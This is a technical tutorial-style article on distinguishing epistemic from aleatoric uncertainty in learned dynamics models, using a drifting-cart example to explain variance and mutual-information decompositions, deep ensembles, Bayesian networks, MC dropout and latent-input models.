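# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in neural dynamics models

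## The two kinds of uncertainty in a learned dynamics model

A dynamics model predicts a system's next state, or a probability distribution over next states, from its current state and the action a controller applies. For a cart on a floor, the state is its position and speed, and the action is the push of the motor. Engineers have long derived such models from physics. When the physics is too complicated or the constants haven't been measured, they fit the model to recordings of the system instead. A neural dynamics model is a neural network trained this way.

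Learned dynamics models are used mainly in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict the system and then uses the predictions to plan its actions. This approach is appealing because it needs less data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained such an agent on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. It matched the performance of Soft Actor Critic, a method without a dynamics model, with an eighth of the data.

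A common way to write the system is

$$x' = f(x, a) + w$$

where $x$ is the state, $a$ the action and $x'$ the next state. The function $f$ is fixed but unknown. The term $w$ is process noise, a random disturbance that enters at every step and averages out to zero. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, assumes additive noise of this kind and builds its approximation of $f$ from two parts, one that holds whatever engineers already know and one that they learn from data. The noise need not be equally strong everywhere. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) lets its size depend on the state and the action, as it would for a cart that rattles more at high speed.

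So a prediction of $x'$ can miss because the model has $f$ wrong or because $w$ happened to be large. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty due to randomness in the system, given the variables that the model observes. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define it as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, which here is the variance of $w$ and doesn't depend on any fitted network. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which $f$ is the true one, and Chua and colleagues expect it to vanish in the limit of infinite data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% and be quite unsure of that figure.

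### A cart with an unknown drift

Suppose a cart stands on a slightly tilted floor with its motor off. Every second it moves by an unknown drift $d$, in metres, plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.04 m² (a standard deviation of 20 cm). We assume for now that the noise variance is known. We want to estimate $d$ from $n$ observed displacements $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and then predict the next one.

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a distribution over $d$ before any data. A flat prior treats every value as equally plausible. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data under each value of $d$ gives the posterior, the distribution over $d$ after the data:

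$$p(d \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i (y_i - d)^2}{2 \cdot 0.04}\right) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{n(d - \bar{y})^2}{2 \cdot 0.04}\right)$$

The distribution over $d$ is a Gaussian centred on the average displacement $\bar{y}$, with variance $0.04/n$. The next displacement is uncertain both because $d$ is uncertain and because the displacement has its own noise.

| Observations | Epistemic variance | Noise variance | Total variance |
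|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.0404 |

As the number of observations grows from 4 to 100, the standard deviation of the drift estimate falls from 10 cm to 2 cm. The standard deviation of the prediction falls only from 22.4 cm to 20.1 cm, because noise was already the main source of uncertainty.

The same law holds in textbook linear regression. Gruber and colleagues give the usual prediction interval for a linear model, and with a constant as its only input, the variance behind the interval reduces to $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. They add that even in a linear model the total does not split additively. Their remark is consistent with the table because it is about the interval's width, which depends on the square root of the summed variances. At $n = 4$, for example, standard deviations of 20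 cm from noise and 10 cm from epistemic uncertainty combine to 22.4 cm, not 30 cm.

The noise variance is also the numerator of $0.04/n$, so it determines how quickly the epistemic variance falls with more data. If the noise variance were 0.16, the cart would need 400 observations instead of 100 to bring the epistemic variance down to 0.0004. The true aleatoric and epistemic variances are therefore linked even under perfect inference. If a floor is rougher at one end, the drift there will be less certain after an equal number of recordings. Exact Bayesian inference would therefore fail a test of an uncertainty estimator that increases the noise, holds the amount of data constant, and checks that the epistemic variance stays the same.

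In practice, the noise variance also has to be estimated from data. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on buildings. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from a finite record, so their description of the randomness has epistemic uncertainty. For the cart, the usual estimate of the noise variance has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, which is 82% at four observations and 14% at a hundred. An estimated noise variance of 0.04 after four seconds of recording is therefore only a rough guess.

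### Entropy and mutual information

Variance is one measure of uncertainty. Entropy is another, and it measures how unpredictable an outcome is from the probabilities alone:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum, and the entropy of a Gaussian rises with the logarithm of its variance.

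Mutual information is the expected drop in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply it to the outcome $y$ and the weights $\mathcal{W}$ of a Bayesian neural network (a network with a probability distribution over its weights):

$$I(y; \mathcal{W}) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}}\left[H(y \mid \mathcal{W})\right]$$

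The first term on the right is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over all the models that remain plausible. The second term is the entropy that would remain, on average, if we knew the true weights. The difference is the part of the entropy that comes from not knowing the weights.

A coin example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman shows why the subtraction is necessary. One coin is known to be fair. Another has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The averaged prediction is 50% heads for both, so each has an entropy of one bit. The fair coin's bias is already known, so its entropy stays at one bit and its mutual information is zero. Learning the second coin's bias would reduce its entropy to 0.72 bits on average, so its mutual information is 0.28 bits. Distinguishing the two coins requires a distribution over models, because the single predicted probability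 is the same for both.

For the drifting cart, with $d$ in the role of the weights, the mutual information is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 1/n)$, about 0.16 bits at four observations and 0.007 at a hundred. Quadrupling the noise variance quadruples the epistemic variance, which is an absolute quantity in square metres. It doesn't change the mutual information, which depends only on the ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance, so the noise variance cancels. Both measures are correct, so the statement "the epistemic uncertainty went up" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

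### More data, but which data?

The $1/n$ law holds because every observation carries information about $d$. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where the training observations carry no information about the unknown. All the training data lie at one of two possible inputs, where outcomes are fair coin flips. At the other input, the outcome equals a hidden bit that is independent of the training data. The mutual information between the hidden bit and the outcome at the unvisited input stays at one bit however many training samples are collected, but a single observation at that input reduces it to zero.

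The uncertainty in Young's case is clearly epistemic, but the popular definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more data would exclude it. It is safer to define it as the part that should shrink with informative data. Young also analyses a noisy version in which a small fraction $\eta$ of the samples comes from the neglected input. The uncertainty then falls, but $n$ samples barely reduce it unless $\eta$ is at least around $1/n$. Similarly, if a cart has spent all its time in one half of a room, more data from that half would do little to reduce uncertainty about the other half.

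### Wind with and without a sensor

Now let part of the cart's noise be wind. Say that of the variance of 0.04, gusts contribute 0.03 and bumps in the floor 0.01. To a model without a wind sensor, all of it is noise. Fit a sensor, and the wind speed $v$ becomes one more input whose effect the model can learn. The law of total variance does the bookkeeping, as Gruber and colleagues show for omitted variables in general:

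$$\mathrm{Var}(x' \mid x, a) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\mathrm{Var}(x' \mid x, a, v)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_v\left(\mathbb{E}[x' \mid x, a, v]\right)$$

The model without a sensor has a total uncertainty of 0.04. Of this, 0.01 remains random when the wind is known, and the wind explains the other 0.03.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) leave the choice to the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise call the split a modelling convention. But *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives radioactive decay as a case where physical law makes the randomness irreducible. Even under this convention, once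 the observed variables are fixed, the variance of $x'$ given those variables is a fact about the system, and an estimate of it can be right or wrong.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that extra inputs generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn. For the cart, the sensor's effect on epistemic uncertainty depends on the wind speed. If the wind's effect is linear and $v$ is the wind speed, scaled so that the recorded speeds have mean 0 and variance 1, the epistemic variance after $n$ observations is $0.01(1 + v^2)/n$. At $n = 100$ this is 0.0001 in average wind, lower than the 0.0004 without a sensor, because the reduction in noise outweighs the uncertainty from the extra coefficient. In a gale five standard deviations above average it is 0.0026, which is higher than without the sensor.

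The higher number is the accurate one. In that gale, the model without a sensor misses by 87 cm on average, but its predicted standard deviation is still about 20 cm. When a model averages over an unobserved variable, its noise estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong on a particular day.

### When no setting of the model is right

So far we have assumed that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the true dynamics. If none does, the model is misspecified. Suppose the cart's floor has two slopes, so that the drift is 0.1 m per second in the left half of the room and 0.3 in the right, but the model still has a single number $d$. With equal data from both halves, the estimate converges to 0.2, which is 10 cm off everywhere. The posterior still narrows as data accumulate. Its standard deviation is about 2 cm after 100 observations and about 2 mm after 10,000, so the same error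 grows from roughly five posterior standard deviations to fifty.

Likelihood-based fitting generally behaves this way. Gruber and colleagues show that the estimate converges to the member of the model family closest to the truth, whether or not the family contains the truth. If the model also estimates the noise variance, that estimate converges to 0.05 instead of the true 0.04, because it includes the drift's squared error of 0.01.

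Researchers disagree about whether to call this error aleatoric. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, describes two camps. One counts the error as aleatoric because infinite data would not remove it from the chosen model class. The other does not, because a better model class would remove it. The classical decomposition splits squared prediction error into noise variance, the variance of the estimate across datasets, and squared bias, which suggests treating this error as a separate term. Of the three terms, only the variance of the estimate has to fall as data of the same kind accumulate.

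Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that this third term essentially disappears for very flexible learners such as deep networks. A network could certainly fit a floor with two slopes. Gruber and colleagues object that the argument requires every relevant variable to be available and measured without error. For example, if the wind blows steadily through a whole recording session, all $n$ observations share the same push. The error in the estimated drift then has a variance of $0.03 + 0.01/n$, which never drops below 0.03, even with a larger network. A model that assumes independent noise would instead compute a variance that goes to zero as $n$ grows.

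### Why a learning agent needs the split

A model might predict a variance of 0.08 for the cart's next position in both a corridor and a loading bay. The corridor floor is rough and the agent has recorded it thoroughly, so nearly all of this variance is noise. In the bay, noise accounts for only 0.04, and the rest comes from the agent having a single recording. Ninety-nine more recordings would reduce the predicted variance to 0.0404 in the bay but leave it at 0.08 in the corridor. Near a ledge, the agent would therefore need a permanent safety margin in the corridor, but in the bay it could narrow its margin after taking some careful measurements.

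*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) turns this into a procedure in which the agent follows only plans that are safe under every dynamics function still plausible, and explores until its uncertainty about the dynamics is below a set tolerance. An agent that mistakes noise for ignorance would keep measuring the corridor even though more data could not reduce the noise. Mistaking ignorance for noise is more dangerous. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty makes random events dependent on one another. For the cart, an error in the estimated drift pushes every future step in the same direction, whereas independent noise partly cancels.

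Even a correct split depends on an adequate model family. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters* treats predictions as reliable where separately trained networks agree, and explicitly assumes that the networks have enough capacity. Copies of the one-number drift model, each trained on plenty of data from the two-slope floor, would agree almost perfectly on 0.2, even though one number cannot describe both slopes.

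## How neural networks represent noise and ignorance

The cart's drift was a single number, and Bayes' rule gave its uncertainty exactly. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, and in its simplest form it outputs one estimate of the next state with no measure of uncertainty. (Chua and colleagues have the network predict the change in state, which they add to the current state.) Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error, which moves the output towards the average outcome but doesn't capture how widely outcomes scatter around it. Minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian whose variance is fixed at 1. For the cart, that would mean 1 m², twenty-five times the true noise variance, whether the floor was smooth or rough.

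### Predicting a variance as well as a mean

To represent noise, the network needs a second output. For each state variable it now predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, both of which depend on the state and the action. The training loss becomes the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the predicted Gaussian gives the observed next state a high probability density. For one observation, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, write it as

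$$\ell = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x, a)}{2} + \frac{(x' - \mu(x, a))^2}{2\sigma^2(x, a)} + \text{constant}$$

The second term divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for any error. The first term increases with the predicted variance. Suppose the network predicts the cart's mean correctly and the squared error averages 0.04 m². Leaving out the constant, a predicted variance of 0.01 gives an average loss of −0.30, and 0.16 gives −0.79. The minimum is −1.11, at exactly 0.04. In general, the best variance at an input is the average squared error there, so the network can learn the noise level without noise labels, including how it differs between the rougher and smoother ends of the floor.

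A variance must be positive, but a raw network output can have either sign. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the output through a smooth function that is always positive and add a small minimum such as $10^{-6}$. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the network output the logarithm of the variance instead. The network's last layer outputs a mean and a log variance for each state variable. Predicting a separate variance for each variable takes little compute, but it leaves out correlations. If a gust pushes the cart's position and speed up together, the model represents the push as two unrelated disturbances.

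### Why one network cannot express ignorance

A network's predicted variance does not measure its total uncertainty, because it can shrink as data get scarcer even though the total uncertainty grows. Suppose the network for the drifting cart has only two parameters, a constant mean and a constant variance. Minimising the loss sets the mean to the average displacement and the variance to the average squared deviation from it. With $n$ observations, that variance is $0.04(1 - 1/n)$ on average. At four observations this is 0.03, while the correct total variance, with the noise level known, is 0.05. At one observation the mean fits the data perfectly, so the predicted variance goes to zero and the loss falls without limit, while the correct total variance rises to 0.08.

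The variance output measures scatter around the network's own fit, and a network with little data can fit it so closely that little scatter remains. The loss is a sum over training points, so it doesn't determine the variance at states with no data, where Chua and colleagues saw the output occasionally collapse to zero or explode.

A trained network provides one candidate for the dynamics $f$ and one for the noise. Epistemic uncertainty depends on which other candidates would fit the data about as well, and a single set of weights contains no information about them, however well the network is trained.

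### Training several networks

The simplest way to get other candidates is to train more networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train $M$ of them independently, each with its own mean and variance outputs, and recommend five as a default. They combine the predictions with equal weights:

$$p(x' \mid x, a) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_m(x, a), \sigma_m^2(x, a)\right)$$

When each network in an ensemble predicts a Gaussian, their combined prediction is a mixture of Gaussians. For convenience, researchers often replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. That variance can be split into the average of the members' predicted noise variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

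The members of an ensemble must differ for their disagreement to be informative, and there are two common ways to make them differ. One is random initialisation, where each network starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. The other is the bootstrap, where each network trains on its own dataset of $N$ recordings, drawn with replacement from the original $N$. Some recordings then appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a particular recording is missing is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, about 37% for large $N$, so each network sees only about 63% of the distinct recordings.

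Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this loss of data made their predictions worse, and they relied on random initialisation with the full dataset. They note that the bootstrap is useful for learners without randomness of their own, and the one-number cart model is one of these. Its training ends at the same average from any starting value of $d$, so random initialisation produces no disagreement. The bootstrap does better with a hundred observations, where the variance between resampled averages is close to the correct 0.0004, and with four, where it averages 0.0075 compared with 0.01 for the exact posterior. With one observation it also fails, because every resample contains the same recording and all members agree, even though this is when the cart's drift is least certain.

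A large network is much less constrained than the cart model. The loss forces the ensemble members to give similar outputs near the training data, but many weight settings achieve that, and they extrapolate differently. Chua and colleagues demonstrated this on 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve with a wide gap in the middle of the data. Their networks agreed near the points and tended to diverge away from them. The amount of divergence depends on the architecture and initial weights as well as the data, and nothing guarantees that it is right.

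The variance of five members' means is also a rough estimate. If the means were independent draws from a Gaussian, it would have a relative standard error of 71%, by the same formula that gave 82% for the cart's noise after four observations.

### From deep ensembles to dynamics models

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to Bayesian networks that needs few changes to ordinary training. To test whether the variance output helped, they compared it with a common shortcut, which is to train several plain networks on squared error and use only the variance of their predictions. On 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, the shortcut gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks with learned variances. The cart example shows why. Plain networks that have seen plenty of data all predict the same average displacement, so their disagreement goes to zero while the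 cart's actual displacement still varies by 20 cm.

Chua and colleagues applied probabilistic ensembles to dynamics models in 2018, in an agent called PETS. They used five networks, each with a Gaussian output and its own bootstrap dataset, and planned by passing sampled states through them. They also tested the agent without the variance outputs, without the ensemble, and without both. The full agent did best on every task except cartpole. The versions missing one part came close behind, and the version missing both did worst. The comparison shows that both parts help control, but not that either uncertainty estimate is accurate, because it measured reward rather than the error in the estimated variances.

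Researchers modelling dynamics still used this design in 2026. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call it a particularly successful architecture and describe it much as Chua and colleagues did, with bootstrapped Gaussian members and an equal-weight mixture. They report that a one-wheeled balancing robot used such a model to learn to race and, after 11 minutes of real-world data, substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a nonlinear model. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use a probabilistic ensemble to keep a simulated walking robot from falling while it learns. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, combine random initialisation with bootstrap resampling and reduce the mixture to one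 Gaussian, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did.

Ensembles vary mostly in size and in how their members are compared. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters* uses five small members, each with two layers of 64 units, for its cartpole test, while *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 and draws a smaller active ensemble from it. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) compares the members' whole Gaussians in pairs, so members that agree on the mean but predict different variances still count as disagreeing. This detects ignorance about the noise level, which the spread of the means misses. For models that learn from images, *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes ensembles that predict a compressed internal state, so their disagreement concerns that state and not the physical one.

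Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is Bayesian. Chua and colleagues treat the members as approximate samples from a posterior, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguish ensembles from Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the family is true and gradually puts all its weight on the best one. An ensemble keeps its members at equal weight, and the combination can be better than any of them when the truth lies outside the family. In practice, an ensemble has no explicit prior, so if its members disagree too little, there is no stated assumption to identify as the cause or correct.

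### A distribution over the weights

A Bayesian neural network starts from an explicit prior over its weights $\mathcal{W}$, usually a Gaussian centred on zero for each. As with the drift $d$, the data $\mathcal{D}$ turn this into a posterior, $p(\mathcal{W} \mid \mathcal{D})$. The prediction averages over every weight setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(x' \mid x, a, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(x' \mid x, a, \mathcal{W})\, p(\mathcal{W} \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\mathcal{W}$$

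The posterior over the weights $\mathcal{W}$ represents ignorance, while noise is represented by $p(x' \mid x, a, \mathcal{W})$, the distribution of the next state when the weights are known. If this distribution is a Gaussian with a fixed variance, the noise level is the same for every state and action. The noise can depend on the state and action if the network also outputs the variance, as an ensemble member does.

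For the cart this calculation took one line. For a network, nobody can compute the integral exactly, and *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review, attributes the heavy computational cost to the number of weights. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\mathcal{W})$, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its means and variances until $q$ is as close to the posterior as possible. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It contains the unknown posterior, but Bayes' rule allows us to rewrite it:

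$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q(\mathcal{W}) \,\|\, p(\mathcal{W} \mid \mathcal{D})\right) = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{W})\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\mathcal{W}) \,\|\, p(\mathcal{W})\right) \right\}$$

Since $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ doesn't depend on $q$, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the expression in braces. The first term favors weights that fit the data, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior. *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2026) trains with this objective and predicts by drawing several sets of weights from $q$, each acting as an ensemble member, and averaging the results.

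If the prior is Gaussian and the noise variance is known, the cart's exact posterior is also Gaussian, so variational inference would recover it perfectly. A network's posterior is not Gaussian, and the weights are not independent under it, so $q$ can fit it poorly even after training converges.

### Leaving dropout switched on

Dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. It is a standard protection against overfitting that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. Normally all units are on again when the network makes predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, continue to switch units off at random. They run the same input through the network many times and use the spread of the outputs as a measure of ignorance.

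"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" argues that ordinary dropout training already performs a kind of variational inference. Switching off a unit sets a column of a weight matrix to zero, so the random switching defines a distribution $q$ over weights. The paper shows that the usual dropout loss, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process (several Gaussian processes stacked in layers). Engineers can therefore get uncertainty estimates from a network they have already trained with dropout. A variational network with a Gaussian for each weight needs twice as many parameters, because each weight has both a mean and a variance.

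Noise enters as a constant. The predictive variance is the variance across the random passes plus $1/\tau$, where

$$\tau = \frac{p\, l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a unit stays on, $l$ a length scale from the prior, $N$ the number of data points and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large weights. In this basic form, the training settings determine the noise estimate, which is the same at every state. A designer who wants the estimate to differ between the rough and smooth ends of the floor has to add a variance output to the network.

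Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict well beyond the data. A network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted an absurd value. When dropout was left on during prediction, the value was still absurd but came with a wide band of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when the dropout rate is not tuned on the training data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. They find it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

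### A random input for complicated noise

So far, all the noise has followed a single Gaussian around the mean, but noise in real systems can be more complex. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) uses a benchmark called Wet-Chicken, in which a canoeist paddles on a river, 5 units wide and 5 long, that ends in a waterfall. The reward increases towards the waterfall, but a canoeist who goes over it starts again at the origin. The current is stronger on one side of the river, and the turbulence is stronger on the other.

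In the benchmark, a canoeist who is in the middle of the river, one unit from the edge and not paddling, has a next position along the river of $4.5 + 2\tau$, where the turbulence $\tau$ (unrelated to dropout's $\tau$) is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If the result exceeds 5, which has a probability of 37.5%, the canoe goes over and its position becomes 0. Otherwise it ends up between 2.5 and 5. The average outcome is 2.34, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A network that outputs a mean and a variance would do best by matching these two numbers, but its Gaussian would then be densest at 2.34, a position the canoe cannot reach from its starting point.

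Adding more networks to a probabilistic ensemble would not help. With enough data, every member learns the same wrong Gaussian, so the members agree just as the one-number drift models did on the two-slope floor. A distribution over weights doesn't solve the problem either. Different weight settings could in principle predict different outcomes, some over the edge and some not, but each setting has to fit all the recordings. Recordings from nearly the same position include both outcomes, so the data rule out any setting that always predicts only one of them.

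Depeweg and colleagues therefore add an input that nobody observes:

$$y = f(x, z; \mathcal{W}) + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the next state, and $x$ is the current state and action. The latent input $z$ is a new Gaussian random number for each transition, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of constant size. The weights $\mathcal{W}$ have a posterior, as in any Bayesian neural network. For the canoe, with $z$ scaled to variance 1, the network could learn to output 0 whenever $z$ is above 0.32, which happens 37.5% of the time, and to spread the remaining values of $z$ over positions from 2.5 to 5. Both outcomes occur under the same weights, so the variation between them counts as noise. The remaining uncertainty about the weights, such as exactly where the threshold lies, is ignorance.

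The latent input $z$ can stand in for an unmeasured variable, such as the wind in the example of the cart without a wind gauge. Theiterated function $f$ can then learn that gusts matter more at high speed or push in only one direction. During training, each recorded transition gets its own estimate of $z$, in effect a guess at the wind during that second. A new prediction has no recorded outcome from which to estimate $z$, so Depeweg and colleagues (2018) draw it from its prior. The small noise $\epsilon$ remains useful because predictions average over a finite number of samples, and without it the predicted distribution would be a set of isolated spikes.

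In the 2016 experiments, Depeweg and colleagues trained several models on 2,500 random Wet-Chicken transitions. An ordinary network had a slightly better squared error than the latent-input model (1.29 against 1.35) but a much worse average log-likelihood on held-out transitions (−1.76 against −1.06). The latent-input model therefore gave the actual outcomes about twice the probability density. Squared error only tests the mean, so it cannot detect a predicted distribution with the wrong shape. The latent-input model also led to better policies. Their average reward was −2.37, close to the −2.34 that the researchers treat as an upper bound, against −2.71 for the ordinary network and −3.05 for a Gaussian process.

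These results used a divergence other than the standard variational one, with $\alpha = 0.5$ to balance covering the whole posterior against fitting one of its peaks. Standard variational inference lost the second peak entirely in a test where the individual values of $z$ were not learned. A network can also represent several peaks without a latent input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest replacing the single Gaussian output with a mixture when it is too restrictive, and an ensemble of such networks could also represent the canoe's two outcomes.

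The table lists what each class can represent when training succeeds.

| Model class | Training objective | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Squared error | None | None |
| Network with mean and variance outputs | Gaussian negative log-likelihood | One peak, size varies with state and action | None |
| Ensemble of plain networks | Squared error for each member | None | Disagreement between members |
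| Probabilistic ensemble | Gaussian negative log-likelihood for each member | One peak per member, size varies | Disagreement between members |
| Bayesian network with variational inference | Fit to the data minus divergence from the prior | One peak; constant size unless it has a variance output | Spread of $q$ over the weights |
| Dropout at test time | Usual dropout loss with a penalty on large weights | One peak; constant size unless it has a variance output | Spread across random passes |
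| Bayesian network with a latent input | Divergence from the posterior over weights and latent inputs | Several peaks and uneven shapes, size varies | Spread of $q$ over the weights |

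## The variance and mutual-information decompositions

Suppose five ensemble members predict the cart's next position as 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m on both a smooth floor and a rough one. Each member predicts a noise variance of 0.04 m² on the smooth floor and 0.4 m² on the rough floor. The epistemic uncertainty is the same on both floors when measured by variance, but about eight times as large on the smooth floor when measured by mutual information.

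### Splitting the variance

A distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$ has an average squared value of $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the $M$ members and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives the variance of the mixture:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \bar\mu^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

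The first term on the right is the average predicted noise variance, and the second is the disagreement between members. In the example, the members' predictions average 1.0 m, so the disagreement is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/5 = 0.02 m². The total variance is 0.06 m² on the smooth floor and 0.42 m² on the rough one.

This is the law of total variance, which earlier split the cart's noise by wind speed. Now the weights take the place of the wind:

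$$\mathrm{Var}(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}}\left[\mathrm{Var}(x' \mid \mathcal{W})\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{W}}\left(\mathbb{E}[x' \mid \mathcal{W}]\right)$$

The ensemble formula is exact whatever the shape of the members' distributions, because its derivation uses only each member's mean and variance. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as exact for a mixture of Gaussians. The formula splits the ensemble's predictive variance exactly, but the ensemble may still predict the cart's motion incorrectly. For example, the one-number drift model on the two-slope floor learned a noise variance of 0.05 instead of 0.04, and the formula would count all 0.05 as aleatoric.

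### Splitting the entropy

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of the next state and the weights with the distribution they would have if they were independent. For a given state and action,

$$I(x'; \mathcal{W}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x', \mathcal{W})}{p(x')\, p(\mathcal{W})}\right]$$

If we write the joint distribution as $p(\mathcal{W})\, p(x' \mid \mathcal{W})$, the factor $p(\mathcal{W})$ cancels:

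$$I(x'; \mathcal{W}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x' \mid \mathcal{W})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x')\right] = H(x') - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}}\left[H(x' \mid \mathcal{W})\right]$$

This is the identity used earlier for the two coins. The expected conditional entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. In a network with a latent input, $H(x' \mid \mathcal{W})$ is the entropy after averaging over that input.

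Because an ensemble has only $M$ sets of weights, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) treats the ensemble's mutual information as information about the member index, which identifies the network that generated the outcome.

Calculating it for the cart requires the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians, which has no closed form. An upper bound is easy, though, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$. On the smooth floor the mixture's entropy is therefore at most that of a Gaussian with variance 0.06, while each member's entropy is exactly that of a Gaussian with variance 0.04. Subtracting gives

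$$I(x'; \mathcal{W}) \le \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.06}{0.04} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{0.02}{0.04}\right) \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. On the rough floor the same calculation gives $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 0.02/0.4)$, or about 0.024 nats. Both bounds are very close to the true values because a mixture of five evenly spaced, heavily overlapping Gaussians is almost Gaussian.

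Kirsch derives the general formula, $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + \text{disagreement}/\text{noise})$, for ensemble members that are roughly Gaussian with roughly constant noise. When members predict different noise variances, the formula is no longer an upper bound on the true mutual information.

### Information gained about the weights

The joint distribution can also be written the other way round, as $p(x')\, p(\mathcal{W} \mid x')$. Now $p(x')$ cancels instead:

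$$I(x'; \mathcal{W}) = H(\mathcal{W}) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[H(\mathcal{W} \mid x')\right]$$

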